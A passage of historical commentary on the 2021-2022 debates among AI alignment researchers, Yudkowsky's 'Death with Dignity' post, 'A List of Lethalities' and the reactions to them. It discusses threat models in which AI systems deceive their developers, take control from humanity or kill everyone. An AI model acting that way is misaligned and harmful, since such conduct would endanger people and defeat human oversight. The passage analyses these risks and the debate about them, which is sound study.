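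Shah and Yudkowsky had more trouble. Their log opens in November with Shah's draft newsletter summary of the Ngo debate, which described Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah agreed to reword it and asked what the main argument was, if there was one. Yudkowsky also objected that one of Ngo's positions in the draft was "just not plausible", and Ngo had to ask whether he meant the position or Shah's account of it. Shah explained that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky's description of a similar idea.

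Yudkowsky had already suggested in his discussion with Ngo that such mistakes might have something to do with status. If you say that someone attaches great importance to an unimpressive idea, he wrote, you lower that person's standing and make yourself more comfortable. He called this an uncharitable explanation and allowed that people on his own side could make the same mistake. Ngo replied that he had highlighted one thought experiment in his summary because Yudkowsky had described a very similar one as a key moment in his own understanding.

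Later in the conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky gave his most sweeping diagnosis, arguing that optimists stay abstract because any concrete plan would expose the flaw in their hopes. Someone who talks of AI "helping" with alignment research can, when asked how powerful the AI is, imagine a machine that hands over designs for nanotechnology, and when asked how safe it is, imagine one that gives a mathematician a hint. This is a good argument about a real danger in vague language. But Yudkowsky also called himself one of the last people who knew how to say anything concrete, and he wrote out the thoughts he expected in an optimist's head, ending with a complaint that concreteness was "such a conversational no-win scenario".

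Shah answered that it was reasonable to suspect people of this, but said "I don't buy that hypothesis as applied to me". He did not want to debate it. He had the same complaint about stories of doom, which seemed to him vague about how anyone would build the superintelligence and why it would cause extinction. He still offered some concrete stories, most of them about AI systems that translate what happens inside a neural network into human concepts.

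Yudkowsky made specific objections to these. He said that if help with literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million to hire humans to do it. He also said that better tools for looking inside AI systems would give stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill everyone, but no way to stop them. Shah replied that one of his examples did involve changing the system, and concluded that the lack of concreteness was "not in fact the crux of disagreement". They disagreed about how hard it is to align the kind of neural network people were building. Because Shah declined to defend his own character, the conversation turned to the technical substance within about an hour of his reply.

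### The dispute over "mainlines"

In the closing discussion, participants explained why they thought the debates had gone as they did. Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky had different underlying attitudes to high-level abstractions, and that this had limited their progress on the technical questions. He thought more debate would probably run into the same disagreements. It would be more productive, in his view, to try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to work out its conclusions afresh, and then find new ways to explain them.

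Vaniver, who had also commented on the November quarrel, discussed this in MIRI's thread. Yudkowsky seemed to him to speak from a coherent picture of the world, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd". Vaniver was still bothered by the exchange about governments, in which he felt that Yudkowsky had spoken from his mainline, the concrete future he most expected, while Ngo had leaned towards optimism to balance Yudkowsky. He asked whether the difference was a matter of style, a real difference in how people think, or an illusion created by Yudkowsky's confidence.

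Christiano answered that he too had a complete picture, and that it gave answers to far more questions than Yudkowsky's did. His answers were probabilities, but he thought that was better than "bailing" by saying that the future is hard to predict. He attributed the contrast that Vaniver had noticed to "moderate differences in functioning and large differences in communication style", and thought the style reflected different skills, tastes and standards for discussion. Although he gave more weight to style than the other participants did, he also objected on substance that Yudkowsky was "overselling" his way of thinking about the future, and this had drawn him into the debate.

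Shah was puzzled that anyone wanted a mainline. When he called something possible, he meant that he gave real probability to futures in which it happened. Choosing one future and speaking only from it seemed to him "so obviously a bad way to reason" that he suspected he had misunderstood the idea.

Soares gave the best reason for wanting a concrete scenario. People who cannot picture every possible future often think in terms of separate properties, and may not notice when two of them are incompatible. His example was someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd. Showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not help, because the person needs to produce one number that is both. He said that almost nobody visibly attempted the equivalent for hopeful AI scenarios, and asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in full detail. Another commenter, whom Vaniver calls John, explained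 that the example need not be likely. An engineer who finds one design that meets every requirement knows that the requirements don't contradict each other, and can see what the requirements leave open. Shah agreed that this was very useful and said he often did it, but thought "mainline" was a poor name for it.

Vaniver suspected that thinking about properties separately makes people too hopeful. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so anyone who treats the two properties as independent will multiply ½ by ½ and conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Shah pointed out that the same error can also make an estimate too low. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4, so multiplying by the half that are even gives 12.5% for both properties, but the right answer is 25% because every number divisible by 4 is even.

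Vaniver gave the real example of plans to grow meat in vats, which count on improving every measure at once even though some improve with bigger vats and others with smaller ones. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. People had listed the many abilities it would need and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all, but a fairly simple training method produced them together. Neither example shows whether power and safety conflict in alignment, as even and odd do, or can be achieved together, as the Dota skills were. The two camps had disagreed about that from the start.

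### From method to competence

The debate about how to reason was turning into one about who reasoned well. Vaniver told Shah that a single unexamined assumption could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true figure was 100%. Shah answered that this would push him towards optimism only if he was already biased that way. He knew Yudkowsky thought he was, but disagreed. Vaniver replied that Yudkowsky suspected nearly everyone of this bias, and so would reasonably suspect Shah without clear evidence against it. Yudkowsky took optimism as a sign of the bias, so it is hard to see what evidence an optimist could have offered.

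Vaniver also worried that people kept inventing alignment schemes and asking Yudkowsky to find the flaw, like amateurs who design their own encryption. Shah objected to the implication. He said he did try to break his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses, and usually did not ask for them "because I don't expect his answer to be useful to me". In the past, he had also not expected a reply, and he supposed that Christiano and Ngo felt much the same. Vaniver apologised for his framing and praised work at Christiano's organisation as a great example of people breaking their own proposals. He still thought Yudkowsky was right about many of the problems he identified.

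Shah's remark in MIRI's thread is important evidence about why moderates did not seek out Yudkowsky's criticism. He had compared Yudkowsky's diagnoses with his own judgment and found them unconvincing. He did not mention rudeness or fear for his reputation, and greater courtesy would presumably not have made the criticism more useful to him. He was only guessing about Christiano's and Ngo's reasons, though. All three were also established researchers who could safely ignore Yudkowsky's opinion, and a newcomer might have had other reasons for not asking for it.

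One participant, apparently Vaniver, then expressed "mixed feelings" about Yudkowsky's habit of matching what people say to a pattern and replying to whatever would produce that pattern in his own head, "which only sometimes corresponds to the generator in the other person's head". The logs contain clear examples. Near the start of their first session, Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who thought alignment was not so hard usually had a particular method in mind and had missed a flaw in it. Ngo replied that he was not confident in any particular method and was uncertain across a wide range of possibilities. In the second log, Yudkowsky wondered whether he had accidentally refuted Ngo's objection, and Ngo told him, "That wasn't my objection".

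Someone who has had the same argument for fifteen years will recognise patterns, and their guess will sometimes be right even when the other person denies it. Ray, another commenter on the thread, remembered insisting to a friend that he had good reasons for a view while the friend insisted that he was biased. He eventually decided that both were true. But a debater who relies on such guesses needs to check them, and the paraphrasing that Soares had proposed would have been a way to do so. Another of the debaters pointed out to Vaniver a problem that checking cannot solve. Other people will seem to lack a coherent picture of a subject if they know less about it than you do, but also if you are overconfident about it, and the two cases look the same from the inside.

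### How much the style mattered

Some of the trouble came from wording alone. Yudkowsky had said that the world's last hope was a "miracle", and Ngo took this to mean something that had almost no chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant a surprise that his model did not allow for, and he put the chance that one would save the world at less than 10%, partly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of it. After they cleared this up, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI systems think. In the same log, they also lost time on the failed paraphrase and on Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about Ngo's objections.

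Better manners would not have brought Ngo and Yudkowsky to agreement. They disagreed about whether useful but not yet dangerous AI would exist for years before anything catastrophic happened, and nobody could check that in 2021. Vaniver and Shah were very courteous in their long exchange in MIRI's thread, corrected each other's misunderstandings, and conceded points, but at the end they still disagreed about whether Shah's way of thinking leads to optimism.

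Whether the talks stalled also depends on what people wanted from them. Shah said he wanted to acquire mental models he could use in his research, and that changing anyone's P(doom), their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, was not one of his goals. He could not point to a specific change of mind, but he was confident he could now state Yudkowsky's position much better than before. Soares thought the first two sessions had gone slightly better than he expected.

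The participants were also friendlier than their worst moments suggest. Yudkowsky signed off one session with "Good night, heroic debater!" Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work who took part in later conversations, thanked Soares, Yudkowsky and especially Ngo, and said he had learned several new things from seeing Yudkowsky's views tested so thoroughly. In the closing discussion, readers praised the openness of the series, and the person who wrote MIRI's index to it said they had loved the conversations.

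One reader who had just finished the whole series said that years of reading about alignment had left them distrustful of every research proposal but reluctant to criticise any: "what if I'm not smart enough to understand them properly?" The reader was frustrated to discover that the experts seemed to have been talking past each other, but thanked the participants for publishing the debates and resolved to publish more and ask more questions.

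## April 2022: the "Death with Dignity" post and the reactions to it

On 1 April 2022, a few weeks after MIRI opened its closing discussion of the recorded debates, Yudkowsky announced in the title of a LessWrong post that MIRI had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He had used a similar phrase in the November question-and-answer session, and he now recommended the attitude to everyone who shared his pessimism.

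Yudkowsky began by writing that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He said that MIRI had not solved it but at least knew that, and that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Olah's methods for looking inside neural networks might at best let somebody at DeepMind give a speculative warning that a system was planning to deceive people, and that the managers would then find reasons to carry on. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

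Yudkowsky thought that people who believed humanity had almost no chance of survival would struggle to keep working, because "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they stop tying their motivation to survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, a goal they could achieve. He defined dignity mathematically, so that a project earns it by raising the log odds that humanity survives.

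### Dignity in bits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which in base 2 is log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the event. Even odds give a value of zero, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

At a 1% chance of survival the log odds are log₂(1/99), or about −6.629. At 2% they are log₂(2/98), or about −5.615, a gain of about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% gains only log₂(51/49), or about 0.06 bits. Matching the gain from 1% to 2% would mean going from 50% to about 67%. On this scale, work that raises a tiny probability only slightly can still count as a large achievement.

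One commenter pointed out that log odds are an odd thing to maximise, because doing so can make extinction more likely. A gamble with equal chances of leaving humanity a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the guaranteed 0.5%, so a person maximising dignity would choose the guaranteed 0.5%. Yudkowsky replied that in the long term people should maximise the probability of survival itself. He meant log odds as a short-term guide for people who have very low chances now and expect more opportunities later, much as a gambler with many bets ahead stakes only a fraction of the bankroll on each. So he intended dignity mainly as a way to stay motivated, not as a replacement for the goal of survival.

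Christiano seems to have liked the post's use of log odds more than anything else in it. A commenter whom another participant calls Paul, evidently Christiano, disagreed with most of the factual claims and disliked "most of the words", but thought log odds would help people with very different forecasts talk to each other. He imagined a major research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. These changes look very unequal as percentages, but in bits they are about 1.17 and 1.01. He and Yudkowsky could therefore roughly agree on how much the discovery had helped while disagreeing about whether anyone would survive. Yudkowsky had just publicly called Christiano's schemes hopeless, but the post's wording did not keep Christiano, at least, from joining the discussion and giving a better argument for the measure than Yudkowsky had.

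### Warnings against false hope and rash acts

Yudkowsky wrote most of the post as answers to an imaginary questioner. One early question is whether people should act as if their clever scheme will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky said no, because people who reason like this stop living in the world they believe is real, which is where he thought any unexpected hope would have to appear. They also rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If someone makes three, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a situation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

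He also recommended sharply discounting a plan's apparent chance of success. If a plan seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If a plan in a complicated and untested field seemed to have a 40% chance, he would give it none. He compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where unforeseen problems are common. The comparison supports some discount, but he offered no evidence for one this large. Such a discount would also rule out nearly anything a moderate could propose, because moderates usually claim only a fair chance of success.

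His other warning was for the readers he expected to think that lying, or something worse, was justified if the world was at stake. His example was robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people see at once that the robbery would have bad consequences beyond the theft itself, while others count only the money that reaches the poor. He wanted the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He also argued that if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word when cooperation was most needed, and that there was no point in giving up one's principles if failure was nearly certain anyway.

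Some of these answers are impatient. When the questioner persists about the benefits of lying, Yudkowsky tells them never to reason with expected utilities again: "It is an art not meant for you." When asked about running through the streets wailing, he recommends breaking down privately in the bedroom, or with a trusted friend, because public panic would make other people associate the belief with foolishness. The questioner is invented, but a reader with the same questions might well have felt that Yudkowsky was talking to them.

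The questioner in Yudkowsky's post asked whether it was unwise to speak plainly when some readers might be driven to desperation. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that this had not worked particularly well. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger, even though some who overheard might panic.

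Exhaustion affected the pessimists as well as their critics. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had burned himself out "to some degree", and was now taking some time partly off.

### What was the joke?

Near the end, the questioner notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, "or rather, it's a preview of what might be needful to say later" if matters ever became that desperate. The questioner is relieved, but Yudkowsky then says that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true.

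Readers could take this literally and conclude that the situation was not yet desperate, or take it as a joke about a joke and conclude the opposite. One commenter said that if Yudkowsky did think things were this bad, the answer was a lie of the kind he had just condemned. In November he had called the situation "incredibly grim", and Soares had written that he knew of no plan with much hope. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a lie has to be intended to deceive, and that a man who calls himself a teapot deceives nobody. The commenter asked what everybody was supposed to know in this case. Another participant said it wasn't clear to them and that perhaps the post really was a joke. Vaniver suspected that Yudkowsky wanted to give people a way to dismiss the forecast if they needed one for their mental health. If so, this was considerate, but it left readers guessing about his actual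 opinion.

The "0%" confused people too. Bensinger, a close colleague of Yudkowsky's, told a worried reader that it obviously did not mean zero. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, still couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant 0.1, 0.001 or something far smaller. When someone suggested one in a billion, Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's estimate were that low. He would be less shocked by one in 100,000, although that was much lower than his own estimate.

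Bensinger then posted a long clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest of the post honestly described how Yudkowsky saw the situation and an attitude that Yudkowsky found fairly motivating and suggested to others who shared his pessimism. Bensinger said that MIRI was not giving up or requiring its staff to think in terms of dignity, and that it would become more optimistic if the evidence improved. He acknowledged that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success very unlikely. But he said this was not wildly different from the past, citing a 2014 newspaper report that Soares saw only a 5% chance of making advanced AI safe enough. Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico but later changed his mind again.

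Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below about 5%. As evidence he gave five answers from MIRI staff to a survey he had run the year before: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger (2021), *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports that the survey asked how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The percentages therefore cover futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential, as well as those in which AI kills everyone. One respondent complained that the wording could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been better still.

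The answers show disagreement inside MIRI. Of the five respondents who listed MIRI as their affiliation, two gave no more than a 4% chance of avoiding this kind of failure, while the other three gave at least 30%. But the answers came from May 2021, and 17 people at MIRI had received the survey. Bensinger said that the sample might be much gloomier or more hopeful than MIRI as a whole. Across all 44 respondents, who came from several organisations, the median answer to the same question was 30%. The title of Yudkowsky's post had encouraged readers to mistake his opinion for that of the field, or even of his own institute.

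### Distress, resolve and the upvotes

Readers left more than 500 comments on LessWrong. These show that people reacted in several very different ways, but not how common each reaction was, because they leave out readers who were too upset to write and most of those who were indifferent.

Some readers were badly distressed. One said that the post had literally brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. The same person guessed that the subject badly hurt something like 10% to 40% of AI researchers, but had no data and said they did not know much about researchers' states of mind. Another reader was told that facing reality need not mean feeling terrible, and answered that for them the two could not be separated. "I'm going to go drinking," they wrote. When somebody wondered whether the post had really demotivated anyone, a user called Mawrak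 replied that it was severely demotivating and that nobody wanted to work on dying with dignity. (Someone immediately answered that they did.)

Other people felt better after reading the post. One commenter was calmer and appreciated the frankness. Another sent the post to their elderly father, who had no idea why anyone worried about AI. He replied that nobody gets out alive and that his child should pray, and the commenter said this somehow helped.

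Yudkowsky's forecast also led some readers to stop relying on experts and begin working on alignment themselves. One said that the post, along with a research report whose strategy they found unworkable, had made them realise that "we actually have no idea what to do". They had set aside four days, later that month, to see whether they could make any progress, and other commenters pointed them to courses and career advisers. Someone else decided to reorganise their life, and a reader called Aditya concluded that the problem could not be left to the experts and wrote that Yudkowsky "is not a god". Others said that they accepted the forecast because it was Yudkowsky's, which people argued about in June. The thread does not show how many of those who resolved to help were still doing so a few months later.

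One reader complained about the post's popularity, saying that seeing so many upvotes "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". They found the post unpleasant, thought it would not make anyone more productive and did not consider it even a good example of its kind, and they asked people to explain their votes. Some had wanted to reward candour, although one participant doubted that "candid" was the right word for a text whose sincerity had taken so long to work out. Another reader upvoted it because they wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug. A reader who disagreed with the post, and put the chance of success at about 30%, upvoted it because they thought it important for people to share their beliefs openly.

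A high score therefore did not mean that readers agreed, though a newcomer could easily think it did. One newcomer had clicked on the post because they recognised Yudkowsky's name. They apologised for being new and asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would kill humanity. "We're not," somebody answered, and explained that some people upvote whatever brings useful considerations into a conversation. Although the thread was unusually emotional, several regulars praised the newcomer for asking a basic question, recommended introductory reading and wrote short explanations.

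The best-known objection came from the user AI_WAIFU, who began with "Fuck. That. Noise." and said trying to die with dignity amounted, emotionally, to giving up. AI_WAIFU wanted to look back one day on having fought for a wonderful future, and expected Yudkowsky's attitude to make people gloomy and ineffective. Bensinger said he loved both the comment and the post. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people should use whichever attitude worked for them.

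One participant asked readers to be slower to downvote, so that people would not feel pressure to shape their thoughts to win approval. A user called Yitz agreed and began upvoting comments he disagreed with. Another, Lone Pine, said the post had annoyed them enough that they wanted to be more candid. Shimi had said something similar in November, when annoyance finally led him to criticise MIRI in public. So a provocative tone can draw out objections as well as suppress them, at least from people who write when annoyed.

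### Fears of desperation and of a bad reputation

Some people worried more about what others might do than about their own feelings. In *Death and Desperation*, a LessWrong user accepted Yudkowsky's reasons for the phrase but feared it would make vulnerable community members desperate. The writer argued that people who feel that their families are in danger and that they have no options left may start to find violence appealing, especially if they are lonely and dream of saving humanity. The writer had no solution and asked for ideas. The first commenter found the post at −3 after five votes, which are too few to show that the community did not want to hear the argument, and upvoted it because the point was important.

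The comments on Yudkowsky's own post contained a mild version of what the writer feared. A user called rank-biserial suggested last-ditch strategies that people had previously thought too risky, because "a cornered rat should always fight". The proposals included mass propaganda, shunning AI researchers and shutting down the supply of computer chips. When others objected on ethical grounds, rank-biserial said that people should break moral rules if it improved the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Yudkowsky asked how likely any of this was to work, and rank-biserial admitted that the chances were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan, then, was to do the bad thing and almost certainly have everybody die anyway. He told rank-biserial to "exhale, step back" and not to damage the reputations of people who were preparing for a real opportunity.

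The exchange supports both sides. The post had warned at length against this kind of reasoning, and a reader reasoned that way anyway. But Yudkowsky replied in the thread, several others objected, and the conversation moved on to whether people could become more intelligent. Nothing in the exchange shows that the phrase "death with dignity" made anyone more dangerous than the forecast alone would have.

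One commenter with experience in public relations called Yudkowsky "frankly terrible" at it and expected the post to hurt some readers and put off people who did not share his views. The thread also included a story about someone's brother, who refused to take the risk seriously because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cultish manner. The brother was thinking of controversies from years before, so the new post can't have caused his reaction. Another participant replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have heard of the problem at all. Yudkowsky's manner may attract some readers and repel others. The people it had repelled could have settled the matter, but few of them were likely to be reading LessWrong.

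### "Play to your outs"

The most developed alternative was Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), which accepted nearly everything in the post except the phrase "dying with dignity". Ladish was willing to assume that humanity was very probably doomed, and he agreed that people should improve the log odds of survival, but he found the phrase depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which suggested acceptance to him rather than struggle.

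Ladish's own phrase came from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely to limit the damage. A better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and play in a way that makes use of one if it turns up. Good players know they will probably lose, but they keep trying until the game is over. Ladish said his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and differed only in mindset. He thought people could hold on to hope without deceiving themselves about the probabilities.

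In the comments, Ladish gave one of the few direct reports of harm to a researcher. The day before, he had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had "taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish thought that Yudkowsky was very good at finding flaws in plans and should keep doing so, but that he did not motivate people to invent better ones. The report supports the claim that Yudkowsky's manner harmed people doing the work. But Ladish did not name the researcher, was unsure how large the effect was, and described a loss of motivation rather than a reluctance to speak. Gentler wording might also have discouraged the researcher just as much, since the message would still have been that all their plans would fail.

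Whether the two slogans would lead people to act differently depends on whether they know what could save them. A Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, but Joe Collman, a commenter, objected that nobody knows humanity's outs, and that people who act on the few they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Someone who sees buying time as the only hope might support a harmful scheme to delay AI without asking what else it would damage. Collman also thought it much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment, so even a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

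Another commenter explained how aiming for dignity might guide someone who has no winning plan. A programmer who can't find a bug can still tidy up the code, which makes the bug easier to find later. Similarly, a researcher may not know whether either of two projects improves humanity's chances, but still see that one is a saner and more serious response to the problem. On this view, people aiming for dignity would prepare generally, while people playing to outs would look for a specific way to win and then concentrate on it. A further objection to Ladish's phrase was that a hundred people playing to different outs might get in each other's way.

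The difference narrowed when Ladish described his own work, which was very close to general preparation. He did not know of any outs, so he was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would find one. Ladish's slogan might encourage rashness, while Yudkowsky's might discourage people from looking for plans at all. Bensinger thought both had a use. He had gone through his own period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017 and considered it important, but he didn't want that mood during everyday tasks. He expected many people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings to do better work by thinking about outs.

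### Advice on living with the forecast

After Yudkowsky's post, so many community members wrote about how to cope that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) compiled a guide, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, with emotional strategies from those posts and some older essays. They published an expanded edition in 2023. They thought there was no single right way to respond and that advice could help one person but harm another.

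The advice varies widely. Ruby, a LessWrong writer whose essay the guide recommends reading first, wrote that any way of coping should keep a person in touch with reality. Turner argued that a high probability of disaster does not oblige anyone to be miserable, because people are not characters in a tragedy. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best with what they had, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea without the word "dying". Anna Salamon argued that AI was an emergency in one sense, but for most people not the kind that justifies burning out now. The writer Valentine went further, saying that for many people on LessWrong, anxious thinking about AI had become an addictive way to avoid feeling pain in their bodies. He advised them to stop if they were ready.

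These writers mostly treated distress as something to manage in oneself, and few of the pieces in the guide ask Yudkowsky to write differently. That is sensible if the forecast is correct, since no wording could make extinction comfortable. But it also meant that people who disagreed with the forecast got help coping with it more readily than help evaluating it. The guide includes a few exceptions, such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds's essay giving concrete reasons for hope.

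### Whether the forecast needed better reasons

A commenter thanked Bensinger for his clarification but said that Yudkowsky's statements had caused confusion and concern. Bensinger suspected that this implied an unfair rule, under which people could share a low P(doom) freely but had to meet a much higher standard to share a high one. He said that both are claims about the world and should receive the same scrutiny. As in November, he was wary of any norm that would make people censor alarming opinions.

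His principle is correct, and log odds show why. Someone who starts from even odds needs about 6.6 bits of evidence to become 99% sure of catastrophe, and the same amount to become 99% sure of safety. The amount depends on how far the estimate moves, not on whether the news is good or bad. An optimist who puts the risk at 1% should therefore give readers as strong an argument as a pessimist who puts it at 99%.

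The commenter replied that they objected to Yudkowsky giving a very extreme forecast without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind, and that they were not asking for a higher standard for pessimists. Bensinger answered that the recorded debates were meant to provide the background. He said MIRI had chosen to publish too much and, because few people had time to read it all, to rely on summaries and follow-up questions. The commenter had already noted that the debates were so long and complicated that the blogger Scott Alexander had written a summary of just one of them.

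The commenter had the better case on this point. Yudkowsky had given many arguments in the debates, but in the new post he mostly took the conclusion for granted and did not explain why he had become gloomier since the year before. Bensinger's clarification only partly explained the change. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become more pessimistic, were less sure which actions would help, and now put more hope in frank conversation.

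The commenter added that Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly every approach to alignment would fail but had not said what the people working on them should do instead. Some of those people felt, as the commenter roughly put it, that he had "hung them out to dry". Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's own answer from November, which began with "I don't know". Then, as in the November quarrel, he followed Yudkowsky's harsh verdict with practical advice of his own, which included trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to understand what happens inside AI systems, and building teams that could take advantage of a surprise.

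Yudkowsky had given his reasons more fully in a private draft that listed his arguments for doom, but only some people had seen it. One reader strongly upvoted the post because they had read this draft. They found the draft so informative that they would have given up several months of their life to read it if people around them had not already been discussing it. They called the public post a "rant" by comparison, so opaque that they were not certain it did more good than harm. Other commenters asked for copies of the draft. Yudkowsky published a version of it in June as "A List of Lethalities", but for the two months before that, most of the people he had told to give up hope could not examine his full case.

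## June 2022: why critics of "A List of Lethalities" kept objections private

### The list and its tired author

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, subtitled "A List of Lethalities", which gave his full case for expecting catastrophe in 43 numbered points. He explained in the preamble that he had tried several times to write something better organised and had failed, because readers have different reasons for hope and some get loudly upset if he does not address theirs first. He settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he thought "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing. The wording echoed his April post about dying with dignity.

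Most of the list consists of arguments that readers can examine, unlike most of the April post. Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would accept any method that let people use a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of its killing more than a billion of them. He thought people could find such a method given a century and unlimited retries. But he expected them to get only one "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone. He also expected them to have little time to prepare, because five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He argued that developers can only train for safety on systems too weak to be dangerous, and that the training will probably fail on stronger ones. His main evidence was that natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet they invented contraception once they were clever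 enough.

The list's last seven points are about other people. Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety did not seem to him "remotely productive" on its lethal problems. He repeated his November complaints about publishable problems and wasted money. He had worked out the dangers without needing to be persuaded, and found it hard to hope for real alignment work from people who had needed persuading. He said that reading the list could not make somebody a core researcher, because that took the ability to write it unprompted, which was "what makes somebody a peer of its author".

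He also described himself as worn out. He said he lacked the stamina to be a star researcher, or to supervise funders and tell them which work was good, and that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse. He wrote that a world that was going to survive would not leave the job of pointing out lethal problems to "one tired guy with health problems". In April he had said that he was partly burned out. In June he also complained that he was still the one writing this list twenty-one years after he took up the problem.

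Yudkowsky treated the lack of other lists as evidence about other people's abilities. He considered but doubted one kinder explanation, that somebody else had the knowledge but could not write clearly. He did not discuss the possibility that capable people were keeping what they wrote private. Two weeks later he met someone who had privately written down objections to his arguments, though not further dangers.

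### Objections made in public

Many people did object openly, and *AGI Ruin* eventually had more than 700 comments. MIRI researcher Hubinger disputed the claim that nobody else could have written the list, and matched its points to passages others had already published. Vaniver agreed that little of the material was new, but thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new entries. Yudkowsky then invited Hubinger to name difficulties missing from the list, offering "bonus points" for any that Yudkowsky had not invented himself, and remarked that much of the field was "myself wearing various trenchcoats".

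Hubinger listed five difficulties off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for looking inside an AI model could not prove it safe unless the people using them also had access to its training process. Yudkowsky thought his own difficulties were more central, but he urged Hubinger to turn the five into a post and keep adding to it for as long as he could. The challenge was boastful, but it drew a useful answer, at least from someone whose standing was secure.

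Matthew Barnett, another critic, posted a long summary of why he rejected Yudkowsky's picture of the future. He argued, among other things, that humans owe their power over other animals less to raw intelligence than to accumulated knowledge and culture, which the first general AIs would share with us. Vaniver replied that this made things worse, since AIs could copy their minds and learn directly from each other's experience. Readers gave Barnett's comment a score of 145, but their separate agreement votes totaled −31. The two kinds of vote are meant to allow this. The result counts against any claim that LessWrong simply buried dissent, though it can't show what happened to objections that nobody posted.

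Other commenters argued about the tone. One was sorry to hear about Yudkowsky's health and praised him for building the field, but said it was counterproductive to insult people who might help, or to demand that they acknowledge he was smarter. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent "a fair number of years, being politer than this", and that people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He expected bluntness to fail too, but he preferred to fail in a new way. The user lc said the change in tone had already altered some of their life decisions.

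A master's student in machine learning, who had become a fan of Yudkowsky's older writing only that week, feared that such posts would scare away the one genius the field needed. Someone else credited Yudkowsky's harshness, in his fiction and in the April post, with pushing them to improve themselves and to pledge part of their income to charity. Another commenter thought people kept confusing speaking aggressively to wake readers up with stating an important belief that is bound to offend, and was much warier of a rule against stating such beliefs than of one against aggressive speech. One participant suggested user research to find out how the post affected people. This was a good idea, because the people arguing about it had only their own reactions to go on.

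Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote a point-by-point response, liked the rants. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that they contain information about Yudkowsky's state of mind and how he judges the situation, and that leaving them out would mislead readers. He also wanted somebody else to write a better-organised version without the ranting, for occasions that called for one.

Mowshowitz almost didn't respond, because he does not work in AI safety and was afraid of wasting people's time and making stupid errors. He changed his mind because many people seemed to want his view and anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He agreed with most of the list and mainly doubted that rival developers would catch up so fast. His fear of looking foolish is harder to blame on Yudkowsky's tone alone, since he was broadly on Yudkowsky's side and did not mind his manner.

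### Christiano's reply

Christiano published his answer, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", two weeks after the list. He began by agreeing that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that people might not agree about the danger until it was upon them, and that many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties. Yudkowsky had been making a stronger version of the last point since November.

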